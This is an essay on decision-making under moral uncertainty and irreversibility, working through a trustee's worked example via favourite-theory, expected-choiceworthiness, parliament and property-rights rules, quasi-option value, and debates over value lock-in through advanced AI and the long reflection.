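The most direct rule is to do whatever the account with the highest credence recommends, which here means selling. Philosophers call this "my favourite theory". Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014) defends it for moral theories, which cover duties as well as value, but the rule works the same way for accounts of value. Many people already follow something like it when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

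Its main attraction is that the trustee never has to compare accounts. She doesn't need to know whether a loss of 10 on B is large or small by A's standard, because she ignores B unless A ranks her options equally. If it does, Gustafsson and Torpman's version lets her consult the next most credible account. Since A ranks selling higher, she would sell even if the loss on B were 10,000.

The rule's result also depends on how she divides up the accounts. If she realises that A comes in three versions and gives each a credence of 0.2, B becomes her favourite at 0.3, and she should keep the archive. Yet all three versions of A favour selling, and she has learnt nothing that counts against any of them. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the agent is certain that they will never recommend different things to her. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*,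 object that this divides theories too finely. They imagine Tracy, who is almost certain that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, but unsure how much more. She gives 1 per cent credence to each of 98 versions of this view and 2 per cent to utilitarianism, which counts all benefits equally. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and under the rule she should act on it.

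*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) replies that if the 98 versions obviously belong together, there must be a better way of counting theories, and the rule can use it. This is a fair reply, but someone still has to find that method, and it will have to handle cases less obvious than Tracy's.

He nevertheless rejects the rule for a different reason. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one, and that reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. If she follows her favourite theory, she will take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports.

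If the first theory is true, the paper has a 0.6 chance of supporting it. Her policy's expected value on that theory is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option would give her 4. The figures are the same if the second theory is true. So she can tell in advance that her policy does worse than always taking the safe option on both theories. She doesn't need to compare the theories' units, because each calculation uses only one theory's numbers.

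In Gustafsson's second version, an independent chance event determines her options, which may seem less contrived than having the paper's argument affect them. With the same change in credence, the favourite-theory policy then has an expected value of 5.3, against 6 for playing safe. The trustee faces the same problem if she expects to go on learning about value, because giving each year to whichever account is then ahead is the same kind of policy. She could avoid the problem by making a plan now and sticking to it, but then she would have to ignore whatever she learnt.

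### Weighing the stakes

MacAskill and colleagues recommend *maximising expected choiceworthiness* when theories are comparable. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. The agent calculates as in Bayesian decision theory, with moral theories in place of states of the world and choiceworthiness in place of utility. For selling the archive, compared with keeping it, the total is

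0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −2.4,

so the trustee should keep it, although she thinks it more likely than not that selling would be better.

People routinely reason this way about facts. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a one-in-a-thousand chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity unless somebody spends a million dollars on a device to deflect it. We should build the device even though it will almost certainly be a waste of money. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it also makes sense to give intermediate probabilities to basic moral claims, even if their truth, unlike an asteroid strike, could not have been otherwise. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise either, but anyone who hasn't worked it out would be sensible to pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

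They also describe a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that counts as a person, but unsure whether chickens do. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which it is before deciding how to handle her uncertainty.

Hedging can favour an option that no single account recommends. In another of their cases, Susan has medicine that she can give to a human patient or a chimpanzee, or divide between them. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Dividing the medicine is slightly wrong on either view, but giving all of it to either patient is extremely wrong on one of the views. Dividing it seems right, and she could not have reached that decision by accepting either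 view as a premise. For the same reason, the trustee shouldn't extend her acceptance of A from ordinary grants to the archive.

### Ten of what?

The total of −2.4 depends on measuring A and B on the same scale. An account can imply that one loss is ten times as bad as another without fixing the size of either, much as the same temperature difference is 10 degrees in Celsius and 18 in Fahrenheit. If the trustee divides all of B's numbers by ten, B's ranking of the options and its comparisons between losses stay the same. But selling the archive is now worse by only 1 on B, so the total becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.3, and she should sell.

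Philosophers call the difficulty of comparing amounts of value across accounts the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Treating one unit on each account as equal doesn't solve it. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. In a world of eight billion people, making one person better off by one unit raises the total by one and the average by one eight-billionth. Equating the units would therefore leave average utilitarianism with almost no influence, and any other exchange rate seems arbitrary.

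Ted Lockhart suggested treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. In the archive case, selling then scores 0.6 and keeping scores 0.3, so the trustee sells. With only two options and two accounts that rank them in opposite orders, this method always picks the option ranked first on the account with the higher credence, so the size of the loss on B no longer matters. Sepielli objects that Lockhart imposes a comparison on theories instead of finding one, and that the appeal to fairness is misplaced because no one can treat a theory unfairly.

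MacAskill and colleagues propose giving every theory's values the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. With only two options, this leads to the same choice as Lockhart's method, and Gustafsson shows that his example of the new paper counts against both. Measuring variance over all possible options would avoid that result. But on some theories, such as total utilitarianism, there is no limit to how good an option could be, so the variance over all possible options is undefined. Weighting the options can make it finite, but Gustafsson sees no good reason to choose any particular weights.

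Sepielli once tried to derive a comparison between theories from the theories themselves. Two theories might agree that the gap in value between innocuously raising farm workers' wages and buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat is much smaller than the gap between buying the alternative and paying for cruelty to humans. Perhaps those gaps could then serve as a common scale. Toby Ord and Brian Hedden pointed out that theories can agree on how two gaps compare and still disagree on how big they are. Matching theories in this way can also produce contradictions. Suppose the gaps between five outcomes, from best to worst, are 1, 1, 4 and 4 on one theory and 2, 2, 1 and 1 on another. The theories agree that the first two gaps are equal and that the last two are equal. Matching the first two makes one unit on the first theory worth two on the second, but matching the last two makes it worth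 a quarter of a unit.

Gustafsson argues that even if all theories shared a scale, the problem would return as uncertainty about which version of a theory is true. B would have one version on which the loss of the archive is 10 and another on which it is 1, and arguments for valuing knowledge don't favour either. The trustee would have to divide her 0.3 credence in B between them. She should keep the archive if she gives the version with the larger loss more than about 0.033, a ninth of her credence in B, because the loss is ten times as large on that version.

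Gustafsson still thinks that maximising expected value may be the best approach, even if the exchange rates are somewhat arbitrary. As long as the agent keeps the same rates throughout, she won't follow a policy that does worse on every theory she takes seriously. This suggests that the trustee should choose a rate before the collector calls and not adjust it afterwards. She may not need a precise rate, because with her credences, selling is a mistake if the loss on B is more than twice the gain on A. If losing a unique source for the history of astronomy seems to her far worse than paying for some extra treatment is good, she can decide without knowing whether the loss is 10 or 50 times the gain.

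### Tiny credences, huge numbers

Suppose she also gives a credence of 0.001 to an account on which the letters of the dead are sacred and selling them is worse by 100,000. That account contributes −100 to the total, so A and B no longer affect the decision. If the loss were infinite, any credence above zero would be enough to outweigh them. If two such accounts favored opposite choices, the total would be undefined.

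Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. It also arises for uncertainty about facts, as in Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth any finite sacrifice. So it isn't a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently, but it is a reason not to follow the calculation in every case. The trustee could ignore all credences below, say, 0.01. But then she might ignore a serious view merely because her credence in it is split among two hundred versions, which is the counting problem again. Following only her favourite theory would avoid fanaticism, unless that theory were itself fanatical, but it would give every other account no influence. She might prefer a rule that gives each account some influence and limits how much it can have.

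### Seats and shares

Nick Bostrom proposed such a rule in 2009, based on an idea he had been developing with Toby Ord. The agent imagines a *moral parliament* to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it. In a parliament of 100, the trustee would have 60 delegates for A and 30 for B. The other ten represent the catch-all and abstain because they have no idea what to vote for. The delegates can trade votes before deciding. If they expected the majority always to win, A's delegates would have no reason to trade, and the parliament would simply follow her favourite theory. So Bostrom had the delegates bargain as though each option's chance of passing equalled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

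Suppose a second motion would spend the trust's research fellowship money on clinics instead, a gain of 3 on A and a loss of 4 on B. A's delegates think they have a two-thirds chance of winning each vote. Without a trade, they expect to gain two-thirds of 1 + 3, or about 2.7, and B's delegates expect to lose two-thirds of 10 + 4, or about 9.3. If the two groups agree to keep the archive and move the fellowship money, the result is a gain of 3 on A and a loss of only 4 on B. Both groups are better off by their own standards, and neither has to compare its numbers with the other's. An account with a credence of 0.001 wouldn't get even one delegate.

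Seats are assigned in proportion to credence, but the results may not reflect those proportions. The outcome depends on which motions come up together and how well the imaginary delegates bargain. If the archive is the only motion, for example, B's delegates have nothing to offer in return, and the vote goes 60 to 30 for selling. The delegates also trade only because they have a false belief about the voting. If A's delegates knew that the majority would win, they would refuse the deal and win both votes, for a gain of 4.

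Harry Lloyd's *The Property Rights Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2022) divides resources instead of votes. Each theory gets a share of the agent's resources equal to her credence in it, and its representative can spend that share or trade with the others. If the trust has £100,000 a year, £60,000 goes to A's purposes and £30,000 to B's. The catch-all's £10,000 might pay for research into what is valuable. If the collector offers £40,000 for the archive, A's share of the price would be £24,000 and the catch-all's £4,000. A friend managing B's money could pay them those sums to keep the archive. Whether the friend would spend £28,000 of B's £30,000 this way is one test of whether the archive matters as much on B as its supporters claim.

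This matches commitment to credence exactly, at least in money, but it may not be what the trustee should want. Suppose she does accept an exchange rate, on which a pound spent on A's purposes does as much good if A is true as a pound spent on B's purposes does if B is true, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. Then a pound spent on A has an expected value of 0.6 and a pound spent on B 0.3, so she should spend everything on A. If she instead divides the money in proportion to her credences, and the catch-all's share is counted as worth nothing, the expected value per pound is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45, which is a quarter less.

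Dividing money also works badly when the accounts disagree about what people may do to others. If one account favours painful experiments on animals and another condemns them, the first account's share can fund the experiments unless somebody pays to prevent them. In the parliament, delegates could at least agree to a ban in exchange for something else.

### The father and the driving lesson

All these rules assume that what the trustee should do depends on her credences about value. Elizabeth Harman (2015) denies this in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*. On her view, which she calls actualism, what a person should do usually depends on that person's beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral view is actually true. If A is true, the trustee should sell the archive, whatever her credence in B.

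One of Harman's arguments is that if people should act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view and follows it does what he should, and so isn't to blame. But she describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its money. Max seems clearly to deserve blame. He differs from a woman who gives her husband poison with every reason to think it is medicine, because he knows he is killing innocent people, while she doesn't know what she is giving her husband.

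Harman also gives an example against hedging. Bob taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter Sue. Then he hears speeches claiming that it is gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive, and he gives this claim a credence of 0.1. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, hedging requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he obviously should teach Sue, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

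In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Brian Weatherson rejects hedging because of its motive. He argues that someone who hedges is trying to avoid wrongdoing as such, whereas a good person cares about other people and about particular things that matter. He calls the first motive "moral fetishism", a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Smith. The term fits some anxious people, but the trustee who hesitates over the archive may be thinking about the letters and the scholars who would lose them.

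Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies to Harman that the relevant probabilities are what he calls *epistemic probabilities*, not Bob's own credences. People express an epistemic probability when they say there is a 20 per cent chance of something. Such a remark expresses the speaker's credence, but it isn't a claim about the speaker, and it can be mistaken. Sepielli puts the epistemic probability of the view in the speeches at about zero, so he can agree that Bob should teach Sue. But Bob has to judge the probability for himself, so if he tries to follow Sepielli's rule, he will use 0.1 and keep the car keys.

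Sepielli's other reply is better. An uncertain person can't follow the instruction to do whatever is actually right, because she doesn't know what that is. She can only try her best, and for that she needs a rule that takes the probabilities into account. Sepielli thinks one sense of "should" depends on the true moral theory and another depends on the probabilities of the theories, and that nothing further settles which matters more. This seems right about the trustee. Harman may be right about whether anyone could blame her for selling the archive, but "sell if A is true and keep it if B is true" doesn't help her decide.

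She may also be unsure whether to hedge or follow her favourite theory, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Sepielli thinks this often matters less than it seems. If she is much more confident that she should hedge, then following her favourite rule means hedging. Weighing the two rules by her confidence in each also favours hedging, provided the stakes are similar under both.

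### Being noticed

If B is right, the trustee needs a way to find out. If she always follows her favourite account, B only breaks ties while A stays ahead. She funds no scholars, hears from none, and never sees what an extra year of research produces. Any argument that changes her mind has to come from people she doesn't support. Zollman's doctors had a similar problem when they all switched to the old treatment and stopped producing evidence about the new one.

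Maximising expected choiceworthiness protects B when the stakes for B are high, as with the archive. But with ordinary grants, B gets nothing unless a pound spent on its purposes does more than twice as much good, if B is true, as a pound spent on A's does if A is true. The trustee could go twenty years without making a grant for B's purposes. If she has set the exchange rate too low for B, she will also sell the archive, and she won't be able to detect the mistake from the calculation. The parliament does better, but only if B's delegates have something to trade.

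Of these rules, only the property-rights approach guarantees B some money every year, whatever the stakes and exchange rates. That money will pay people who care about B, and they can tell the trustee what they have found and why they think it matters, though it won't show directly whether knowledge is valuable for its own sake. B's share doesn't have to equal her credence in B for this to work. On the same assumptions as before, giving B 10 per cent and A the rest has an expected value of 0.57 per pound, only 5 per cent less than giving A everything. That seems a reasonable loss to accept in order to hear from B's supporters, and she can still keep the archive because of how much might be lost. The catch-all is harder to provide for, since it has no supporters to pay, but she can pay people to look for accounts that nobody has formulated yet, or keep some of the money until somebody formulates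 one.

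## Choices that cannot be undone

Hearing from B's supporters will help the trustee only if she can still move the money when one of them convinces her, and under the deed she can't. The threshold rule already counts the harm the deed would do if A is false, but it leaves out the possibility of deciding later. If she may know more next year, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which she can estimate.

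### The price of closing an option

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers planners who can develop a stretch of wilderness now, or leave it wild and decide again later. They don't yet know how much people will come to value it, and they can't restore it after development. If they wait and learn that few people care about it, they can still develop it, but learning that it was precious is useless once they have developed it. So planners who compare expected benefits without considering that they may learn more will develop too much, because even a project whose expected benefits exceed its costs can be worth postponing.

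The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Economists use the term *quasi-option value* for the amount that planners should subtract from the value of developing now. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is zero unless the decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of option value, which came from people's dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher's planners care only about expected value, so the result applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

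### Two periods

Suppose there are two periods, and funding A's purpose yields +10 in each if A is right and −10 in each if it isn't. With a credence of 0.6 in A, the expected value of each period is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A permanent endowment funds both periods, so its expected value is 4.

Now suppose the trustee makes a revocable grant and learns before the second period whether A is right. The first period is still worth 2. She continues into the second only if A is right, so that period is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the total is 8. Being able to stop is worth 4, because it gives her a 0.4 chance of avoiding a loss of 10.

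She may not learn anything. If *q* is the probability that she does, the second period is worth 6 with probability *q* and 2 otherwise, so its expected value is 2 + 4*q*. The grants are then worth 4 + 4*q* altogether, of which 4*q* comes from being able to revoke them. If the endowment saves 1 unit of cost, perhaps because nobody has to review applications every year, it is worth 5, which is more than the grants are worth only if *q* is below 0.25.

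She could also leave the money in the bank for the first period and decide after that.

| | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Endowment that saves 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Revocable grants | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Waiting one period | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Waiting is always 2 worse than making grants, because she gives up the first period's good and learns nothing extra. In practice she may learn less, because some things come to light only when she acts. For any *q* below 0.5, waiting is the worst option in the table. If she can't make revocable grants and has to choose between endowing now and waiting, she should endow unless *q* is above 0.5, or above 0.75 if the endowment saves 1.

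She is unlikely to learn the truth about A for certain. Suppose instead that a new argument will appear, and that such arguments support the correct conclusion 80 per cent of the time. The probability that the argument will count against A is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. If it does, her credence in A will fall to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, and she will stop. By stopping she avoids an expected loss of 3.2 and gives up an expected gain of 1.2, so revocability is worth 2, half of what it was worth with certain knowledge. If such arguments support the correct conclusion only 60 per cent of the time, revocability is worth nothing, because even an unfavourable argument leaves her credence at 0.5, which gives her no reason to stop.

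A small chance of learning matters much more over a long time. Suppose there are twenty periods, with a 5 per cent chance of learning the truth after each one. The endowment is worth 40 and the grants about 69, so revocability is worth about 29. With only two periods and the same 5 per cent chance, revocability would be worth 0.2. A permanent deed covers far more than twenty periods, so slow learning can still be a strong reason not to sign.

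Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The trustee's figures illustrate the difference. If she is sure to learn the truth and the endowment saves 1, the prospect of learning raises the value of the grants by 4, to 8. But it improves her position by only 3, because without it she would have signed the deed, which is worth 5.

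Hanemann also found that some of the conclusions change when people can develop part of the land, just as the trustee could endow part of the money. With *q* at 0.5, revocability is worth 2 on the whole sum, so she shouldn't give it up to save 1. But a quarter of the money might be enough to endow a permanent office that provides 0.8 of the saving. Revocability on that quarter is worth only 0.5, so she should endow the quarter and keep the rest revocable.

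### When she should sign

Signing the deed can be the better choice under the same arithmetic. If permanence lets the recipients hire better people and plan further ahead, they might produce 15 a period instead of 10 if A is right, while the loss if A is wrong stays at 10. The endowment is then worth 2 × (0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 10) = 10. The grants are worth at most 8, even if she is certain to learn the truth, so she should sign.

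Letting an opportunity expire while gathering evidence can also be irreversible. A landowner may offer a site for a hospice this spring and never again, and patients who go untreated this year will not get the year back. The OECD also applies the idea of irreversibility to spending that people can't recover, such as money put into a fishing fleet that has no other use. When comparing options, including doing nothing, the trustee therefore has to count the choices each one removes against it.

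She should also ask what she is likely to learn. A trial may show by next year whether a clinic's treatment works, but philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether only experience matters, and there is no particular reason to expect an answer by then. Over a few years, then, yearly grants mostly protect her against being wrong about clinics. A deed that restricted the money to relieving suffering but let her successors choose the clinics would keep most of that protection.

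Some commitments are useful only because nobody can withdraw from them. A threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack won't deter an attacker who expects the victim to back down. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could let a country make such a threat credible and irrevocable, even if carrying it out would hurt the country itself. A threat that works never has to be carried out, but if it fails, the country cannot avoid retaliating, even though by then this may help no one.

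### Tying one's own hands and other people's

The two-period calculation assumes that the trustee will choose better later than she can now. Ulysses expected to choose worse later, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast, where he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He knew how his mind would change and that the change would be a mistake, and his sailors untied him once the ship had passed.

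Derek Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman is harder. The nobleman will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Suppose he asks at forty-five. He may have become greedy, as he feared, or he may have discovered that the estates carry debts that would ruin the peasants. His wife has promised to refuse in either case.

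Jon Elster, a social theorist, had compared constitutions to Ulysses binding himself to the mast, but he later put more weight on the fact that the people who write constitutions mostly bind others. Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Germany's Basic Law goes further and forbids any amendment that would weaken its guarantee of human dignity. Rules like these can protect a minority from a frightened majority, and they let people plan their lives. But hardly anyone now living agreed to them, and the drafters are no longer alive to acknowledge any mistakes they made.

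A founder who writes a purpose into a trust is in much the same position. Thomas Betton, a London merchant who died in the 1720s, left half the income from his estate to ransom British captives in Turkey and on the Barbary coast. By the nineteenth century there was hardly anyone left to ransom, and the courts let the money go to schools. Courts can do this much more easily when a purpose has become pointless than when the trustees have come to think it misguided. So if the trustee restricts the capital to A's purposes, a judge might release her successors from the restriction if there were no suffering left to relieve, but probably not because they had been persuaded that B was right.

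### Values without an end date

Until now, even the best-drafted constitution has depended on people who age, disagree and die. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence. He wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI might change society, and relies partly on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work that people can.

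Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. This definition is broader than the kind of lock-in that the deed creates. If a society settled on an account of value through open debate and would still listen to objections, its values might be easy to predict but still open to revision. MacAskill mainly has in mind people in power who could change course but never will, and that case counts as lock-in in both senses.

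The argument starts with a dominant state that wants its constitution to last. The state trains an AGI to understand the constitution, makes enforcing it the AGI's goal, and gives the AGI control of the army and the police, which by then consist of AI systems and robots. It stores copies of the original AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. Systems that keep learning may drift from their goal, so the state periodically reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

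This assumes that people can give an AI system exactly the goal they intend. If the original AGI has misunderstood a clause, every later check will preserve the misunderstanding.

MacAskill describes several other routes. A ruler who doesn't age, or whose mind runs on a computer, would never have to hand over power. People who can design their successors, whether AI systems or children, can choose what those successors will value. Past moral progress may have depended on each generation not quite sharing its parents' views, and people could lose this source of progress even without a dictator. People may also become able to edit their own minds. A zealot could then make himself certain of his creed and never learn that he was wrong, just as anyone who follows Bayes' rule can never revise a credence of 1.

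The usual causes of upheaval might also disappear. Once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent, new technology will no longer threaten those in power. If territory becomes much easier to defend than to take, which MacAskill thinks plausible for star systems, whoever settles a place first may keep it.

Rulers don't need all this at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Whether this works depends on how fast the risk drops. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, it has about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and it will fall eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.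 Because each stage is twice as long as the last, the yearly risk would have to shrink by three-quarters each time.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

Others had doubted the idea before MacAskill wrote the 2025 paper. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review of his earlier book, calls it contentious that society is plastic now and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that permanent values would require some power to keep its own values stable and impose them everywhere. He thought only one of MacAskill's scenarios came close, in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone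 else, and he was sceptical of that one. He added that even such a power would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. The 2025 paper partly answers Hanson's objection, since treaties, easy defence and designed successors could each preserve values without a single ruler of the world. Even if aliens did eventually end the lock-in, a billion years of mistaken values would still be very bad.

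Lock-in is part of Holden Karnofsky's case that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admitted that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no thorough technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since written a much fuller report, but nobody can test how a society of AI systems behaves over a thousand years. *A Critical Analysis of the Case for Strong Longtermism* questions whether any state of the world other than extinction would persist in the way such arguments require.

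A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of the 2025 paper, offered a shorter argument. Values change largely because technology, the economy and population change. Those changes will slow down after a burst of rapid growth, so values will change more slowly too. This is plausible, but slow change can still add up to a great deal over ten thousand years, and an argument sometimes leads people to change their values without any new technology.

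### The case for a very long pause

MacAskill argued in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses risks making permanent some errors that nobody can see yet. He has also explained why people will be tempted to do it. Someone who values liberal democracy may think it reckless to leave open the possibility that fascists will one day take over, but a fascist can reason the same way about liberal democracy.

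MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time working out what is valuable, before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. They call this the *long reflection*. In a passage that opens Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested that people might complete it before deciding whether to spread to the stars. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) collects estimates of how long it should take, ranging from centuries to a million years.

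The best argument for waiting is quasi-option value. A civilisation that could last a billion years would lose only a hundred-thousandth of that time by waiting 10,000 years. If it shares the trustee's credence of 0.6 in A, and building the future around A is worth +1 if A is right and −1 if it isn't, committing now has an expected value of 0.2. With only a 10 per cent chance that reflection will settle the question, waiting raises this to 0.24. So reflection is worth the delay unless the delay itself has more than about a one-in-six chance of leading to a disaster that leaves nothing of value.

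A long reflection on values might well be dangerous, because someone would have to stop everyone else from doing anything irreversible for thousands of years. A government strong enough to do that could lock in its own values instead of waiting for the reflection to finish. Stocker doubts that people could remove the great risks beforehand or keep the reflection going for 10,000 years without harming themselves. He also suggests that moral philosophy may need to happen amid ordinary life. This seems right, since people have often learnt what a way of living is worth by watching someone try it, and a society that forbids large experiments gives them fewer chances to do so.

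Hanson opposes the long reflection. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* defends it, replying that the disagreement is about values, because Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards. That may be true of Hanson, but it doesn't answer the worry about who would enforce the pause, which people with ordinary values can share.

Time to reflect may not be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realise how bad they are. They could reflect for a million years and become steadily more confident in a mistake, so they would need to correct these flaws first, and they might not succeed. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one version of what he calls "viatopia", a state of society from which people could reach a very good future without having specified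 it in advance.

### When values drift

Future changes of mind may not be improvements. People pick up values from their neighbours, grow tired of causes, or come to believe whatever suits their position, so a society can change its values without learning anything. Competition has a similar effect because it spreads the values of whoever grows fastest, whether or not those values are right. If nothing holds values in place, they might drift for centuries until someone gains the power to make permanent whatever values people happen to hold at the time.

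The trustee can add this to her two periods. Let *d* be the probability that her successor stops funding A for no good reason and lets the money lie idle. That would lose the second period's value of 2, so the grants are worth 4 + 4*q* − 2*d*. The endowment is worth 4 even without any saving, so it is better whenever *d* is more than twice *q*. For example, with a 10 per cent chance of learning and a 30 per cent chance of drift, the grants are worth 3.8.

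Fixing values and leaving them free both look unsafe. A third proposal, made in 2026, is to fix only the procedures by which people correct their values. It says that builders should make powerful AI systems protect the conditions people need to keep improving their values, rather than obey one group of people or pursue a finished account of value. Under these conditions, no one could dominate everyone else or manipulate the arguments. Changes would leave a public record so that people could reverse them, and there would be room to try out unpopular ways of life. Everyone would also have a guaranteed minimum of welfare and rights.

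The argument for it is that people can correct errors they didn't foresee. Engineers get a rocket to Mars by measuring how far it has strayed and adjusting its course, because aiming it once at launch wouldn't be enough. But they know where Mars is, and nobody knows what the right account of value is. So the AI systems would step in only when something threatened people's ability to go on arguing and changing their minds, and would not steer towards any particular values.

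These procedures are not neutral, a limitation acknowledged in the proposal. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum reflects a view about what matters, and it locks that view in even for people who think it mistaken. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good reason for changing a value and what counts as manipulation, and whoever decides has considerable influence over the result. Still, far more people can agree that nobody should silence an objector than can agree on A or B, so making that rule permanent is less likely to lock in a serious error than making A or B permanent.

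A procedure of this kind would have helped the Russian's wife. If she had promised to refuse unless her husband gave a reason that would have persuaded him at twenty-five, she could have ignored his greed and still listened to him about the debts. The trustee could write a similar rule into a deed, which might reserve the money for A's purposes unless her successors publish their reasons for changing them, wait a year, and convince two outsiders who have nothing to gain. Suppose this cuts the chance of drift from 30 per cent to 10, and the chance that they learn something and act on it from 10 per cent to 8. The arrangement is then worth 4 + 0.32 − 0.2 = 4.12, a little more than either the permanent endowment or the ordinary grants.

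## Keeping the world-model and the reasoning open to criticism

A deed that lets the trustee's successors change its purpose is useful only if they can discover that the purpose is wrong. Even successors who are willing to change it might never find a reason to, because the way they spend the money produces no evidence against A, the right account is missing from their list, or they are reasoning badly without noticing.

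### Action that stops producing evidence

Suppose the trustee pays for a pain treatment that she knows helps exactly half of patients. A clinic offers a new treatment that nobody has tried, so she gives equal credence to every success rate from 0 to 1, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Her estimate of the new treatment's success rate then follows Laplace's rule and starts at 1/2, the same as the old treatment's. The new treatment actually helps 80 per cent of patients.

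She gives each patient whichever treatment has the higher estimate, and the new one if the estimates are equal. This is *certainty-equivalent* action, acting as if one's best estimate were true. If the first patient doesn't improve, her estimate for the new treatment drops to (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 1/3, and she goes back to the old one. She learns nothing about the new treatment by using the old one, so her estimate stays at 1/3 and she never tries the new treatment again.

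She will abandon the new treatment the first time its failures outnumber its successes. Call the probability that this ever happens *a*. The first patient has a 0.2 chance of not improving. If he does improve, the failures have to draw level and then go one ahead, and each of these steps has probability *a*. So

*a* = 0.2 + 0.8*a*²,

which has the solutions 0.25 and 1. The treatment works four times as often as it fails, so she has some chance of never falling behind, and the answer must be 0.25. One time in four, she gives the worse treatment to every later patient.

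She applied Bayes' rule correctly to get 1/3 after one failure, but that estimate rests on a single patient, and she acted as though it were as secure as her figure for the old treatment. If the estimate had been too high, she would have kept using the new treatment, seen it fail, and lowered the estimate. An estimate that is too low can last for ever, because she stops using the treatment and learns nothing more about it. Certainty-equivalent action is therefore most biased against whatever a person has tried least, such as a way of life she gave up after one bad week.

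In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi describe a similar trap for a seller who doesn't know which of two demand curves is right. On the first, the chance that a customer buys at price *p* is 1.4 − 0.9*p*. On the second, it is 0.8 − 0.3*p*. The best price is about 0.78 if the first curve is right and about 1.33 if the second is. Suppose she has a credence of 2/3 in the second curve and sets whatever price has the highest expected revenue from the next customer. That price is 1, where both curves give a 50 per cent chance of a sale. Neither a sale nor a refusal can change her credence, so she will keep charging 1 and earn 8 per cent less than she could if the first curve is right, or 6 per cent less if the second is.

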